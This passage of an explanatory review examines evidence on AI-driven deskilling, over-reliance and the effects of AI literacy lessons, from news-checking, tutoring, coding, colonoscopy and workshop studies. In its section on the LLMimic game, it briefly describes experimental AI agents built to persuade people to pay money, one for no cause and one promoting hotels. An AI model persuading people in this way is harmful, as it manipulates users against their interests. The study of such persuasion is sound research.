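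MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (2026) described the larger figure as a decline compared with before the study started, but it compares people just after they had used the chatbot in week 4 with people just after they had used it in week 0. The ability that participants brought to each session fell by an estimated 6.8 points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the result is consistent with either substantial harm or none.

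The decline after using AI came almost entirely from fake items. Accuracy on fake items fell by nearly 13 points from each session to the next, while accuracy on real items barely changed. People seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, not just more willing to call everything real, since that would have raised their accuracy on real items.

It is much less clear that the chatbot caused the drop in scores. As Rani and colleagues acknowledge, the study had no group that did the same task for a month without AI. People may have tired of the task by their third 40-minute session. The study also used only 49 news items, so scores could have fallen because the fakes in week 4 happened to be harder to spot.

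#### The fifth who became passive

Rani and colleagues also compared what participants wrote about the chatbot in the first and last sessions, and sorted the participants into five types. They called 14 people (21%) "Dependency Developers" for moving from relying on themselves to passively accepting the chatbot's guidance. By the end, one described being "fairly passive in this process" while the chatbot checked the stories.

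This classification is shaky because the same participant, P48, also appears among the "Growing Skeptics", who became more critical of the AI, and the paper quotes the same remarks as evidence for both types. The remarks plausibly fit both, since a person who notices that the chatbot did all the checking has been passive but has also thought about it more clearly than most. The 21% is best treated as a rough impression of how people described themselves.

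The conversation logs only partly support the idea that people became more passive. Expressions of agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. But people also questioned it slightly more often in week 4 than in week 0 (15.6% against 12.8%, a difference that could be due to chance), and signs of independent thinking stayed at around 7%. A program produced these figures by searching for phrases such as "you're right" and "are you sure", which is a crude way to measure how people were thinking.

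By the standard of appropriate reliance, participants were also right to agree with the chatbot more. Before the study began, the researchers removed the six news items that their system had misjudged, so the chatbot was nearly always right about the rest. The study therefore can't show whether participants would have caught a mistake. It does suggest that hearing the right answer, with reasons, about a dozen news items taught people little about judging the next one.

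Eighteen of the 67 participants (27%) came to feel that the chatbot was teaching them to spot false news. MIT News reports that about a quarter of participants felt they were improving even as their performance declined, but the published decline is an average for all participants, so we can't tell from it whether those 18 got worse.

### How gradual the change is

These studies did not test the slow decline in effort that warnings about AI often describe, in which each shortcut seems harmless and the damage builds up over years. Liu and colleagues compare this decline to a frog in slowly heating water, but their own experiments lasted about 15 minutes and found a sudden drop when the AI disappeared. The motivation experiments compared one task with the next. Choudhuri and colleagues linked heavier AI use to less reflection, but they surveyed students only once, so they couldn't observe change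 over time.

Sudden drops could still add up to a gradual decline, but only if part of each drop lasts until the person next uses AI. Of these studies, only the one on news comes close to testing this, because it recorded scores at the start of each session, but those scores are too imprecise to settle the question.

Rani and colleagues interpret the smaller decline at the start of sessions as a sign of some recovery in the two weeks between sessions. They may be right, but the two declines differ by 8.5 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way if the two estimates are treated as independent. The data are consistent with full recovery, partial recovery or no recovery.

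Approval habits seem to be changing over months. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without an approval prompt, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. But the population of users was also changing. The increase could reflect individuals growing laxer, newcomers who never wanted prompts, or people learning which commands are safe.

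Proposals for preventing or reversing these effects go further than the evidence supports. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that people who supervise agents regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. Both ideas are reasonable, and regular unaided practice would at least show whether someone can still do the job. But rotation repeatedly moves people from AI-assisted to solo work, the same switch that left people bored in the motivation experiments.

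The researchers who ran those experiments suggest starting the day with demanding solo work and leaving AI-assisted tasks until later. This would avoid the switch from AI-assisted to solo work during the day, though not necessarily the next morning. To find out whether people recover overnight, researchers could repeat the fraction experiment and give the last three problems a day later.

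## Whether the skill needed to check is lost as well

Someone who wants to check an AI's work may lack the skill to do it. A student who never learned to integrate can study a wrong integral for an hour without finding the mistake. Checking is worthwhile only if it has a fair chance of catching an error, and that chance depends largely on skill.

AI could lower that chance in two ways. People may lose a skill they once had, like a doctor who gets out of the habit of searching for small growths because software points them out. Or they may never learn it, like a student whose chatbot does every exercise. People who never learned the skill may not know that anything is missing because, unlike a rusty expert, they have no memory of what good work looks like.

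The evidence on novices is much better than the evidence on experts. Researchers can teach people something new and test them on it in an afternoon, but an expert's ability might take years to decline, and few hospitals would let researchers decide which doctors work without AI for that long.

### Practising with the answers to hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran in autumn 2023 in about 50 classrooms, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints rather than solutions, and some without AI.

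*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that practice scores were 48% higher with the plain chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The 17% is relative, so a student who would otherwise have scored 60 would have scored about 50.

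The tutor version largely removed this harm. Its users more than doubled their practice scores, but in the end they seem to have done only about as well as students who had practised alone. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would therefore have badly misjudged who was learning.

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, tested people after a longer gap. A random half of 120 Brazilian business students could use ChatGPT to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI, and the other half were told not to use AI. Forty-five days later, 85 of the students took a surprise test. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the other group 68.5% (Cohen's d = 0.68).

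The ChatGPT group also studied for less time, an average of 3.2 hours against 5.8. Adjusting for study time cut the gap from 11 points to 6.5, which suggests that studying less explains a good part of it.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Barcaui describes assigning each student one topic but testing everyone on the full set, so students may have met much of the tested material only in their classmates' talks. Students also weren't tested straight after the presentations. For the forgetting curves, Barcaui assumes that both groups started at 100%, so the ChatGPT group may have learned less rather than forgotten faster. Nobody monitored whether the other group avoided AI, though secret use would normally have narrowed the gap.

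### When study time is fixed

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that AI helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. One group could use AI, and about 70% of them did. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

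Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 standard deviations) and 3.9 points higher on the second (0.21). Part of the first gain came from cheating. Students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the test rules, and when Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted it, the gain shrank to 0.15 standard deviations. They found no cheating in the second session, but the gain there is less certain statistically (p = .068).

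Differences in time spent may explain much of why Contractor and Reyes' results differ from Barcaui's. Most students in both of Contractor and Reyes' groups used the full 35 minutes, and they had little reason to finish early because they couldn't leave. At home, students can stop as soon as the essay is done. Contractor and Reyes describe a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI lowered exam scores mainly for those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as their classmates scored the same. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also links AI to shorter study and less knowledge, based on millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform, but it was not an experiment.

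What students ask the AI to do also matters. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, 9% of AI users, probably only six or seven students, had it do the work for them, and the large advantage in their first essays had vanished a week later. Better evidence comes from six experiments, reviewed in the same paper, that randomly steered some learners towards using AI for help instead of answers. Four of them raised later test scores, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four is Bastani and colleagues' experiment, in which students given the tutor scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those given the plain chatbot.

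Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average learning gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). Several tested specially designed tutors or lessons guided by a teacher, so the average may overstate the gain from an ordinary chatbot.

For programming, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined ten studies with 1,069 learners. The result depended on whether students could use AI in the exam:

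| AI in the exam | Studies | Average effect, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not allowed | 7 | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |
| Allowed | 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |

Mixing the two kinds of exam can make AI look like a highly effective teaching tool. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) raises this problem with a meta-analysis of 69 studies, which was meant to measure learning but reported an effect of 0.7 on "academic performance".

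Studying with AI seems to have an average effect between zero and a modest gain on exams taken without it. The 17% loss that Bastani and colleagues found is therefore a poor estimate of the general effect, but a better one for students who can get answers on demand and have little reason to do the exercises themselves.

### Programmers and code they did not write

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested the skills that programmers need to supervise AI, which are closer to the ability to spot a mistake than knowledge of gene editing is. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the library's concepts.

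The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The widest gap was on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the programmers without AI running into more errors during the tasks and having to fix them. This is worrying if we want people to check AI code, because an assistant that prevents mistakes also removes practice in finding them. However, Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned the comparison between types of question, and they didn't test whether the AI group would miss more bugs in AI-written code.

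They also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to debug or verify their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
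| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers who had no AI. The lowest scores came from people who had the AI do their checking for them. The groups are very small, though, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with.

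Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, which gave them little reason to study. Someone who expected to use Trio at work for the next year might have asked more questions. The paper gives fairly good evidence that people who rush through a new task with AI learn less about it. It doesn't prove that AI makes people "slower and dumber", a conclusion that some readers drew and that the programmer Goedecke questions in *How does AI impact skill formation?*

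In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand the program they have just made. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited the code directly, and the other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent group produced more accurate programs in less time, but did much worse on questions about their own code (d above 0.80).

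When they used the agent, weaker programmers handed in code as accurate as stronger programmers' code but understood less of it. An employer couldn't tell from the finished program alone which programmers would be able to check the next one.

Memory may explain part of the gap, since students saw only a few snippets of their code while answering, whereas a reviewer at work can open the file. There was also no clear disadvantage on questions about how the website would behave if a piece of code changed, which are arguably the closest to what a reviewer has to work out.

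### Experienced doctors with the AI switched off

Even the veteran programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study were learning a new library. The main evidence that people lose existing skills comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of their work is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

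*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had nearly 28 years' experience on average. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared roughly three months before the software was introduced with three months after.

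| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and differences in patients' age and sex didn't explain the drop. If the cause was lost skill, the doctors would miss more growths when the software was off and be less able to notice growths it overlooked when it was on.

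But Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

The last row of the table supports this suspicion. Even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas less often than they had on their own before it was introduced, although after adjustment the difference could be due to chance. Lost skill alone would have to be severe to cancel out the software's help, whereas busier clinics or healthier patients would lower detection rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the AI looks helpful in trials partly because doctors in those trials have become worse without it.

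The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the 19 doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The rate for the 14 men dropped by only 2.9 points, which chance could explain. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway, and Budzyń and colleagues say this may have happened at the centres that started highest.

If the doctors did get worse, they may have lost concentration rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Someone who has stopped looking hard could start again tomorrow, but someone who no longer recognises a flat growth could not. Three months seems a short time to unlearn what took decades to master. (The fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues have a similar ambiguity, between lost persistence and missed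 practice.)

Other evidence on experienced workers is more encouraging. An editorial about a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study's findings a "reassuring signal". Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the drafts. It is still unclear whether experts generally lose or gain skill by working with AI.

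There is less evidence that AI weakens thinking in general. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded brain activity while people wrote essays over four months. According to Information Age's *Using ChatGPT can dull your brain*, people who used AI recalled and quoted their own essays poorly and were mostly copying and pasting by the end, while those who wrote unaided had higher brain connectivity.

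Liu and colleagues list this study among those limited by small samples. A larger sample wouldn't fix the main problem with the popular interpretation. Pasting text takes less thought than composing it, so brain activity during pasting is weak evidence of whether the person could still write an essay. It also isn't surprising that people struggle to remember sentences they didn't write.

Gerlich's 2025 survey linked frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking and more cognitive offloading. Shen and Tamkin point out that such surveys are observational and may not capture the effects of AI itself. People who already disliked hard thinking may have been the first to delegate it to AI.

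### Skills people can afford to lose

Some loss of skill may be worth accepting. Many adults would struggle with long division, and plenty of drivers couldn't cross an unfamiliar city without a phone, but they manage well. Their tools seldom fail, and a driver on the wrong street soon notices. As AI becomes more reliable, people can reasonably let more skills go. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because a programmer who forgets a command's syntax can look it up in seconds.

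Barcaui objects that a calculator takes over one task, while generative AI can take over comprehension, synthesis and parts of critical thinking. The kind of error matters too. A calculator's wrong answers nearly always come from mistyped numbers, and catching those takes little arithmetic. Someone who enters 190 × 21 instead of 19 × 21 gets 3,990, and only has to know that 20 × 20 is 400 to notice the mistake. An AI's mistake can look entirely reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the subject.

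A deeper objection is that AI may damage people's ability to learn new skills. People who gave up long division could still learn bookkeeping or statistics. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that societies have recovered from earlier technological change by forming new skills, so damage to that process would be much worse than the loss of any one skill. Fan doesn't claim this is happening. Companies' usage records show what people do with AI but not whether they become more capable, and the experiments cover narrow groups, so nobody can yet say whether skill formation is declining across the population.

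### Which skills checking takes

Checking sometimes takes less skill than doing the work. A student who can't solve 3*x* + 7 = 22 can still check the AI's answer of 5 by putting it into the equation. A cook who can't invent a recipe will still notice that a cup of salt is too much.

Omissions are much harder to catch than visible errors, because noticing them takes most of the skill that the AI was supposed to replace. If software marks a harmless fold of the bowel as a growth, the doctor only has to look at it, but a growth that the software missed will go unnoticed unless the doctor is still searching. Similarly, a tenant can ask about a strange clause in an AI-drafted lease, but needs to know what leases usually contain to notice that the clause about returning the deposit is missing.

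For code, Shen and Tamkin consider debugging, reading and conceptual understanding more important for oversight than remembering syntax. In a survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers said they found and fixed bugs about as often with AI as without it. But they also said that with AI they stepped through code line by line less often and lost track of what it was supposed to do more often. They may be getting as much practice at fixing bugs but less at understanding them.

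People may be able to practise these skills without going back to writing everything by hand. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students worked with an assistant whose code contained deliberate bugs, and reported practising reading, tracing and repairing plausible-looking programs. Those are self-reports, but the exercise restores the experience of running into errors and having to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin's programmers lost when they used AI.

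## What AI literacy lessons change

AI literacy lessons range from a page of text to a full semester. They could change what people know about AI, how much they trust it in general, how well they tell its good outputs from its bad ones, or whether they check its outputs at all. Only the last two amount to using AI critically, and researchers measure those least.

Lower trust can look like better judgment, because either can make people accept fewer wrong answers. Suppose a class accepts 80% of a chatbot's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and then takes one of two lessons.

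| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| After a lesson that only lowers trust | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| After a lesson that improves judgment | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

A researcher who tested the class only on wrong answers would think the two lessons worked equally well. The difference shows only when the researcher compares how often students accept correct answers with how often they accept wrong ones. Checking habits need a different measure, such as a record of whether students opened a second source.

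### A few minutes of reading

Short lessons can change what people know about AI, and the way a lesson introduces a chatbot can change what they believe about it. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), people who explored interactive simulations improved their scores on three of four AI topics, though whether the simulations beat a static lesson depended on the topic. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that a short video presenting LLMs as companions made people more likely to believe that LLMs have intentions or memories. We can't tell from either result whether people would reject more wrong answers.

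Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that took about four minutes. The longer text also explained how ChatGPT predicts text, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. Each student then saw eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

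| | Longer text (19 students) | Short introduction (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Gap | 14 points | 25 points |

Students who read the longer text rejected almost twice as many right answers (36.8% against 19.1%), a difference that chance would not easily explain (p = .025). They accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers, but that difference could easily be due to chance. If anything, the text seems to have made students warier without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

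The title of the paper goes further than the data allow. The 95% interval for the change in wrong answers accepted, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. That range includes both a cut in overreliance of a third and an increase. Puppart and Aru would have needed about 260 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of seven points. With 36 in total, they could reliably detect only a fall of nearly 30 points, which is unrealistic to expect from four minutes of reading.

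A general aversion to ChatGPT is still a good explanation for the 18-point rise in rejected right answers. Puppart and Aru doubt that the text caused such an aversion, because aversion should also have reduced overreliance. But overreliance did fall in their sample, and the interval includes a fall as large as 18 points.

Two details of the design may also have made the text look more harmful than it was. Students who rejected an answer then solved the puzzle themselves from a list of four options, from which Puppart and Aru had removed ChatGPT's answer. A careful student might have clicked "no" to check the answer by working it out, then found the right answer missing. Puppart and Aru would have counted that student as underreliant, although at home the student would have confirmed the answer and used it.

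The researchers also excluded five students for spending less than 30 seconds on the longer text, but reported no such rule for the short introduction. Students who took longer to decide tended to reject more answers of both kinds, so removing hurried readers from one group could have made that group look warier. The effect was probably small, since the remaining students in both groups took about the same time to decide.

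#### Doubt without the skill to use it

Some of ChatGPT's mistakes were visible in its responses. In one puzzle about weighing objects in pairs, its working gave an object a weight of −200 grams, yet 19 of the 36 students accepted the conclusion. A lesson on reading the working before the answer might have helped them.

But students who rejected a wrong answer usually didn't find the right one. Across both groups, students rejected wrong answers 69 times and went on to solve the puzzle in 22 of those cases, or 32%. Guessing among the four remaining options would have been right 25% of the time. A lesson that makes students doubt wrong answers can raise their scores only a little unless it also makes them better at the puzzles.

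Puppart and Aru describe two earlier experiments in which a short text did help. In Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), people followed wrong advice less after reading that the AI does worse on data unlike its training data. Morrill and Noetel (2023) gave university students a five-minute text, and both overreliance and underreliance fell.

The kind of warning may partly explain the first result. People who learn that a model trained on city flats does badly on farmhouses know which of its price estimates to doubt, but a student who learns that ChatGPT sometimes makes reasoning errors still doesn't know which of eight puzzle answers contains one. Another possible reason is that the earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, and Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust a familiar chatbot differently.

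The Estonian sample is too small to rule out a substantial benefit on wrong answers, so that result does not contradict Chiang and Yin. The result on right answers does disagree with Morrill and Noetel, and the way Puppart and Aru counted rejections may partly explain why.

### Two hours of practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Olivier Clerc and colleagues tested a two-hour workshop with 13-to-15-year-olds at a French middle school. The workshop explained how LLMs produce text and why they fail. Students then worked in small groups on a series of goals, each with a suggested prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory response, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if needed.

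Two days later, 76 of these students and 40 others who had not attended worked individually on six science problems using a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but nobody told the students this. The problems were on paper, so students couldn't paste the whole question into the chat.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
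| Accepted good prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted poor prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The training's clearest effect was on follow-up questions. Trained students who had let a poor prompt through were twice as likely to ask one, a fairly large effect (Cohen's d = 0.80). They also got better at judging whether the chatbot's response was correct, in that their judgments depended more on the quality of the prompt.

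It is less certain that the workshop made students better at spotting poor prompts. The gap between their acceptance of good and poor prompts was 23 points with the workshop and 12 without it, but chance could explain the difference (p = .228). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped students act on problems they noticed. In support of this, untrained students scored about four points lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they kept it, while trained students scored no lower when they did so. The trained students may have learned what information a prompt has to keep.

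Asking a follow-up question was the right response to a chatbot that lacked information, but it would be a poor response to one that had the facts wrong. The people who questioned an LLM about its planted errors ended up accepting them. The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources or deciding when not to use AI, and Clerc and colleagues state that they measured neither.

The comparison also has several weaknesses:

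- **Assignment.** The school's timetable decided which classes attended. The groups gave similar answers about AI beforehand, but nobody measured their ability in science.
- **Absence.** Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test, more than a fifth of those who attended. If they were less keen than their classmates, the trained group was left with a better selection of students.
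- **Classmates.** The analysis allowed for each student answering several problems but not for students sharing a class and a teacher. This probably makes borderline results, such as the difference in scores (p = .040), look firmer than they are.
- **Timing.** Two days is too short to tell a habit from a fresh memory.

Even so, the workshop is better evidence than most, because students had to use the chatbot rather than just describe themselves. Their self-reports about AI hardly changed, so a school that evaluated the workshop with a questionnaire would have concluded that it achieved very little.

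### Playing the part of the model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a game called LLMimic, in which the player acts as the model. Players first predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers, and finally choose which of two acceptable answers people prefer. These steps simplify the three main stages of training an LLM. A wrong choice raises the player's error score, and short notes explain ideas such as hallucination, the invention of false content. The game takes about 15 minutes.

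Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 American adults to play LLMimic or watch a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked with one of three AI agents. The first asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, the second tried to get money from people for no particular cause, and the third recommended hotels and promoted some of them as "Featured". The researchers counted a person as persuaded if they agreed to pay or picked a promoted hotel.

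People who played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.35 to 0.96). In the video group, 32.4% paid the agent that had no cause, and the same reduction in odds would lower that to about 22%. The interval is wide, so the true effect could be close to zero.

Players also rated their AI literacy higher, at 55.2 points compared with 51.4 on a short form of the MAILS questionnaire. They even rated themselves better at choosing a tool for programming an AI, although the game gives no practice at that. The higher ratings did not explain the resistance to persuasion, since people's self-rated literacy was almost unrelated to whether an agent persuaded them. This fits Verí's finding that self-ratings and test scores barely agree. Trust did not explain the result either, because it fell by about the same amount in both groups.

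LLMimic covers persuasion as well as model training. Players write persuasive messages about losing weight and see how an LLM uses emotional appeals and personal details. They may have recognised the same tactics ten minutes later, in which case a short lesson on sales techniques might have worked just as well. The control video didn't cover persuasion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of playing a model from that of learning about persuasion.

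It is also unclear whether the players made better decisions. They were persuaded less often in all three scenarios, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge looks like general resistance. Refusing to give an agent money for nothing is clearly sensible, but turning down a charity or a suitable hotel may not be.

The researchers see some signs of better judgment in how much people agreed to pay. Among those who agreed to pay anything, players pledged more to the charity than the video group did ($72 against $63) and less to the other agent ($43 against $61). But these averages cover only the people the agents persuaded, and no real money changed hands. People can be generous or careless with imaginary dollars, so the experiment should be repeated with real ones.

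### Courses and training at work

A semester gives people far more time to practise, but most evaluations of longer courses rely on students' ratings of themselves before and after. In *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026), students' ratings of how well they verify AI outputs rose by 1.22 standard deviations, and their ratings for acknowledging AI help rose by 2.40. The rise for acknowledgement is believable because every assignment included a template for it, but the rise for verification may only mean that students had heard a lot about verifying.

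Medical education has the same problem. *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* reports that 139 students rated their own AI literacy 0.98 standard deviations higher after the teaching, but there was no comparison group. The training programmes listed in *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers* include a workshop of 60 to 90 minutes, a half-day summit and a two-day virtual course, and most of their evaluations also relied on before-and-after surveys. An effect of one standard deviation on such a survey should not be compared with the much smaller effects in experiments that tested behaviour.

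#### Doctors with 20 hours of training

One trial did record how trained professionals respond to wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

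Doctors who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups scored the same on the three cases without planted errors, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

These doctors lost 14 points despite their training. But the trial did not test whether the training helped, because every doctor had received it. Untrained doctors might have lost as much, or far more.

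The 14-point loss also combines the effects of following bad advice and missing out on good advice. The comparison group received correct advice on all six cases, which presumably helped. A doctor who rejected every planted error would still have had to solve those three cases without that help, and would probably have scored lower than a colleague who had it. A third group with no AI would show how much each effect contributed.

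#### Evaluating AI work for a semester

Some university courses look at students' work instead of their opinions. *From Understanding to Creation* (2026) describes an AI course for students of any major, in which teams ran an experiment on consumer chatbots and found correct answers backed by invalid reasoning. In a later assignment, students made something with AI, such as a poem or a game, and evaluated the result. In 55% of submissions, students tested the AI systematically, for example by varying a prompt to expose colour bias in generated images. The instructions had not asked for such tests, which suggests that testing was a habit. But this doesn't prove that the course created the habit, because no other group did the same assignment and students knew their evaluations would be graded.

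*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) reports on a semester-long pilot in which students improved at skills they had practised directly in the course, such as choosing a statistical test, but not on a standardised test of critical thinking. The paper points out that such tests deliberately ignore course content and that one semester is short. It also notes that students mostly used the LLM to confirm what they already thought. The pilot did not specifically test how well students criticise AI output, so we don't know whether they improved at that.

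*Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (2026) is the most direct test of evaluating AI solutions as classwork. It involved 220 students in an algorithms course. Working in groups, half the class solved hard problems while the other half evaluated AI solutions to similar problems. Many of the AI solutions were flawed. The halves swapped roles midway through the semester. Their exam scores did not differ detectably, even on questions that resembled the homework.

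This is fairly reassuring for a teacher who fears that students will learn less about algorithms by marking an AI's work. However, the comparison on the final exam is weak because every student had done both kinds of homework by then. The exams also tested algorithms, not error-finding, so they could not show whether students got better at finding AI mistakes after spending weeks looking for them.

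Practising a narrow skill seems to improve that skill, but the benefit doesn't obviously spread to others. The French students practised revising prompts and asking again, and did more of both. The university students got better at choosing statistical tests. A course meant to get people to check facts against an outside source probably needs to have students do so repeatedly, on answers that are sometimes wrong.

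### Who gains most

A lesson could narrow the gap between strong and weak users by teaching beginners what stronger users already know. It could also widen the gap if only people who know enough about a subject can act on the doubts the lesson raises.

*We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* (2025) offers some evidence that lessons can narrow gaps in AI literacy. In this small study, older adults used a teaching tool called Litti, and their average scores rose by 0.72 points for AI knowledge and 0.37 points for detecting AI-generated content. Those who began with the lowest scores tended to improve the most.

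This pattern can appear even when everyone learns the same amount. Some people score low at first because they are unlucky or distracted, and they tend to do better the second time regardless of the lesson. If everyone truly gains *g*, the expected change for a person who starts at *x* is

*g* + (1 − *r*) × (*m* − *x*)

where *m* is the average starting score and *r* is the correlation between the first and second scores, assuming that both have the same spread. With a correlation of .6, a person who starts one standard deviation below average will appear to gain 0.4 standard deviations more than an average person. A comparison group that took both tests without the lesson would reveal how much of the extra gain is due to this effect.

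Results from the French workshop suggest the opposite. Among trained students, those who were better at telling good prompts from poor ones also wrote better final answers, but there was no reliable link in the untrained group. Perhaps the workshop taught students who could already spot a poor prompt how to deal with it, and helped the others less. Clerc and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = .072). They also collected no information on gender or background, so they couldn't compare the workshop's effects by either.

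The Estonian puzzles suggest why weaker students may gain less. Doubting a wrong answer from ChatGPT helps students who can solve the puzzle themselves, but the others can only replace it with a guess. If these weaker students also start doubting right answers, the lesson does harm. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by comparing strong and weak students on both right and wrong answers.

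### After the lesson ends

People who leave a lesson determined to check every AI answer will find that many are right. Rowe (2026), in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, argues that this slowly teaches them to trust AI. As models improve, students catch fewer errors, and the errors they miss are the ones they lack the ability to catch, so every check makes the tool look more reliable than it is.

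For example, suppose a student checks 100 answers, five of which are wrong, and catches two of the errors. The AI will seem to be right 98% of the time, when it is actually right 95% of the time. If a better model makes only one error, and it is too subtle for the student to catch, that model will seem perfect. In both cases, the student has done everything the lesson asked but still overestimates the AI's accuracy.

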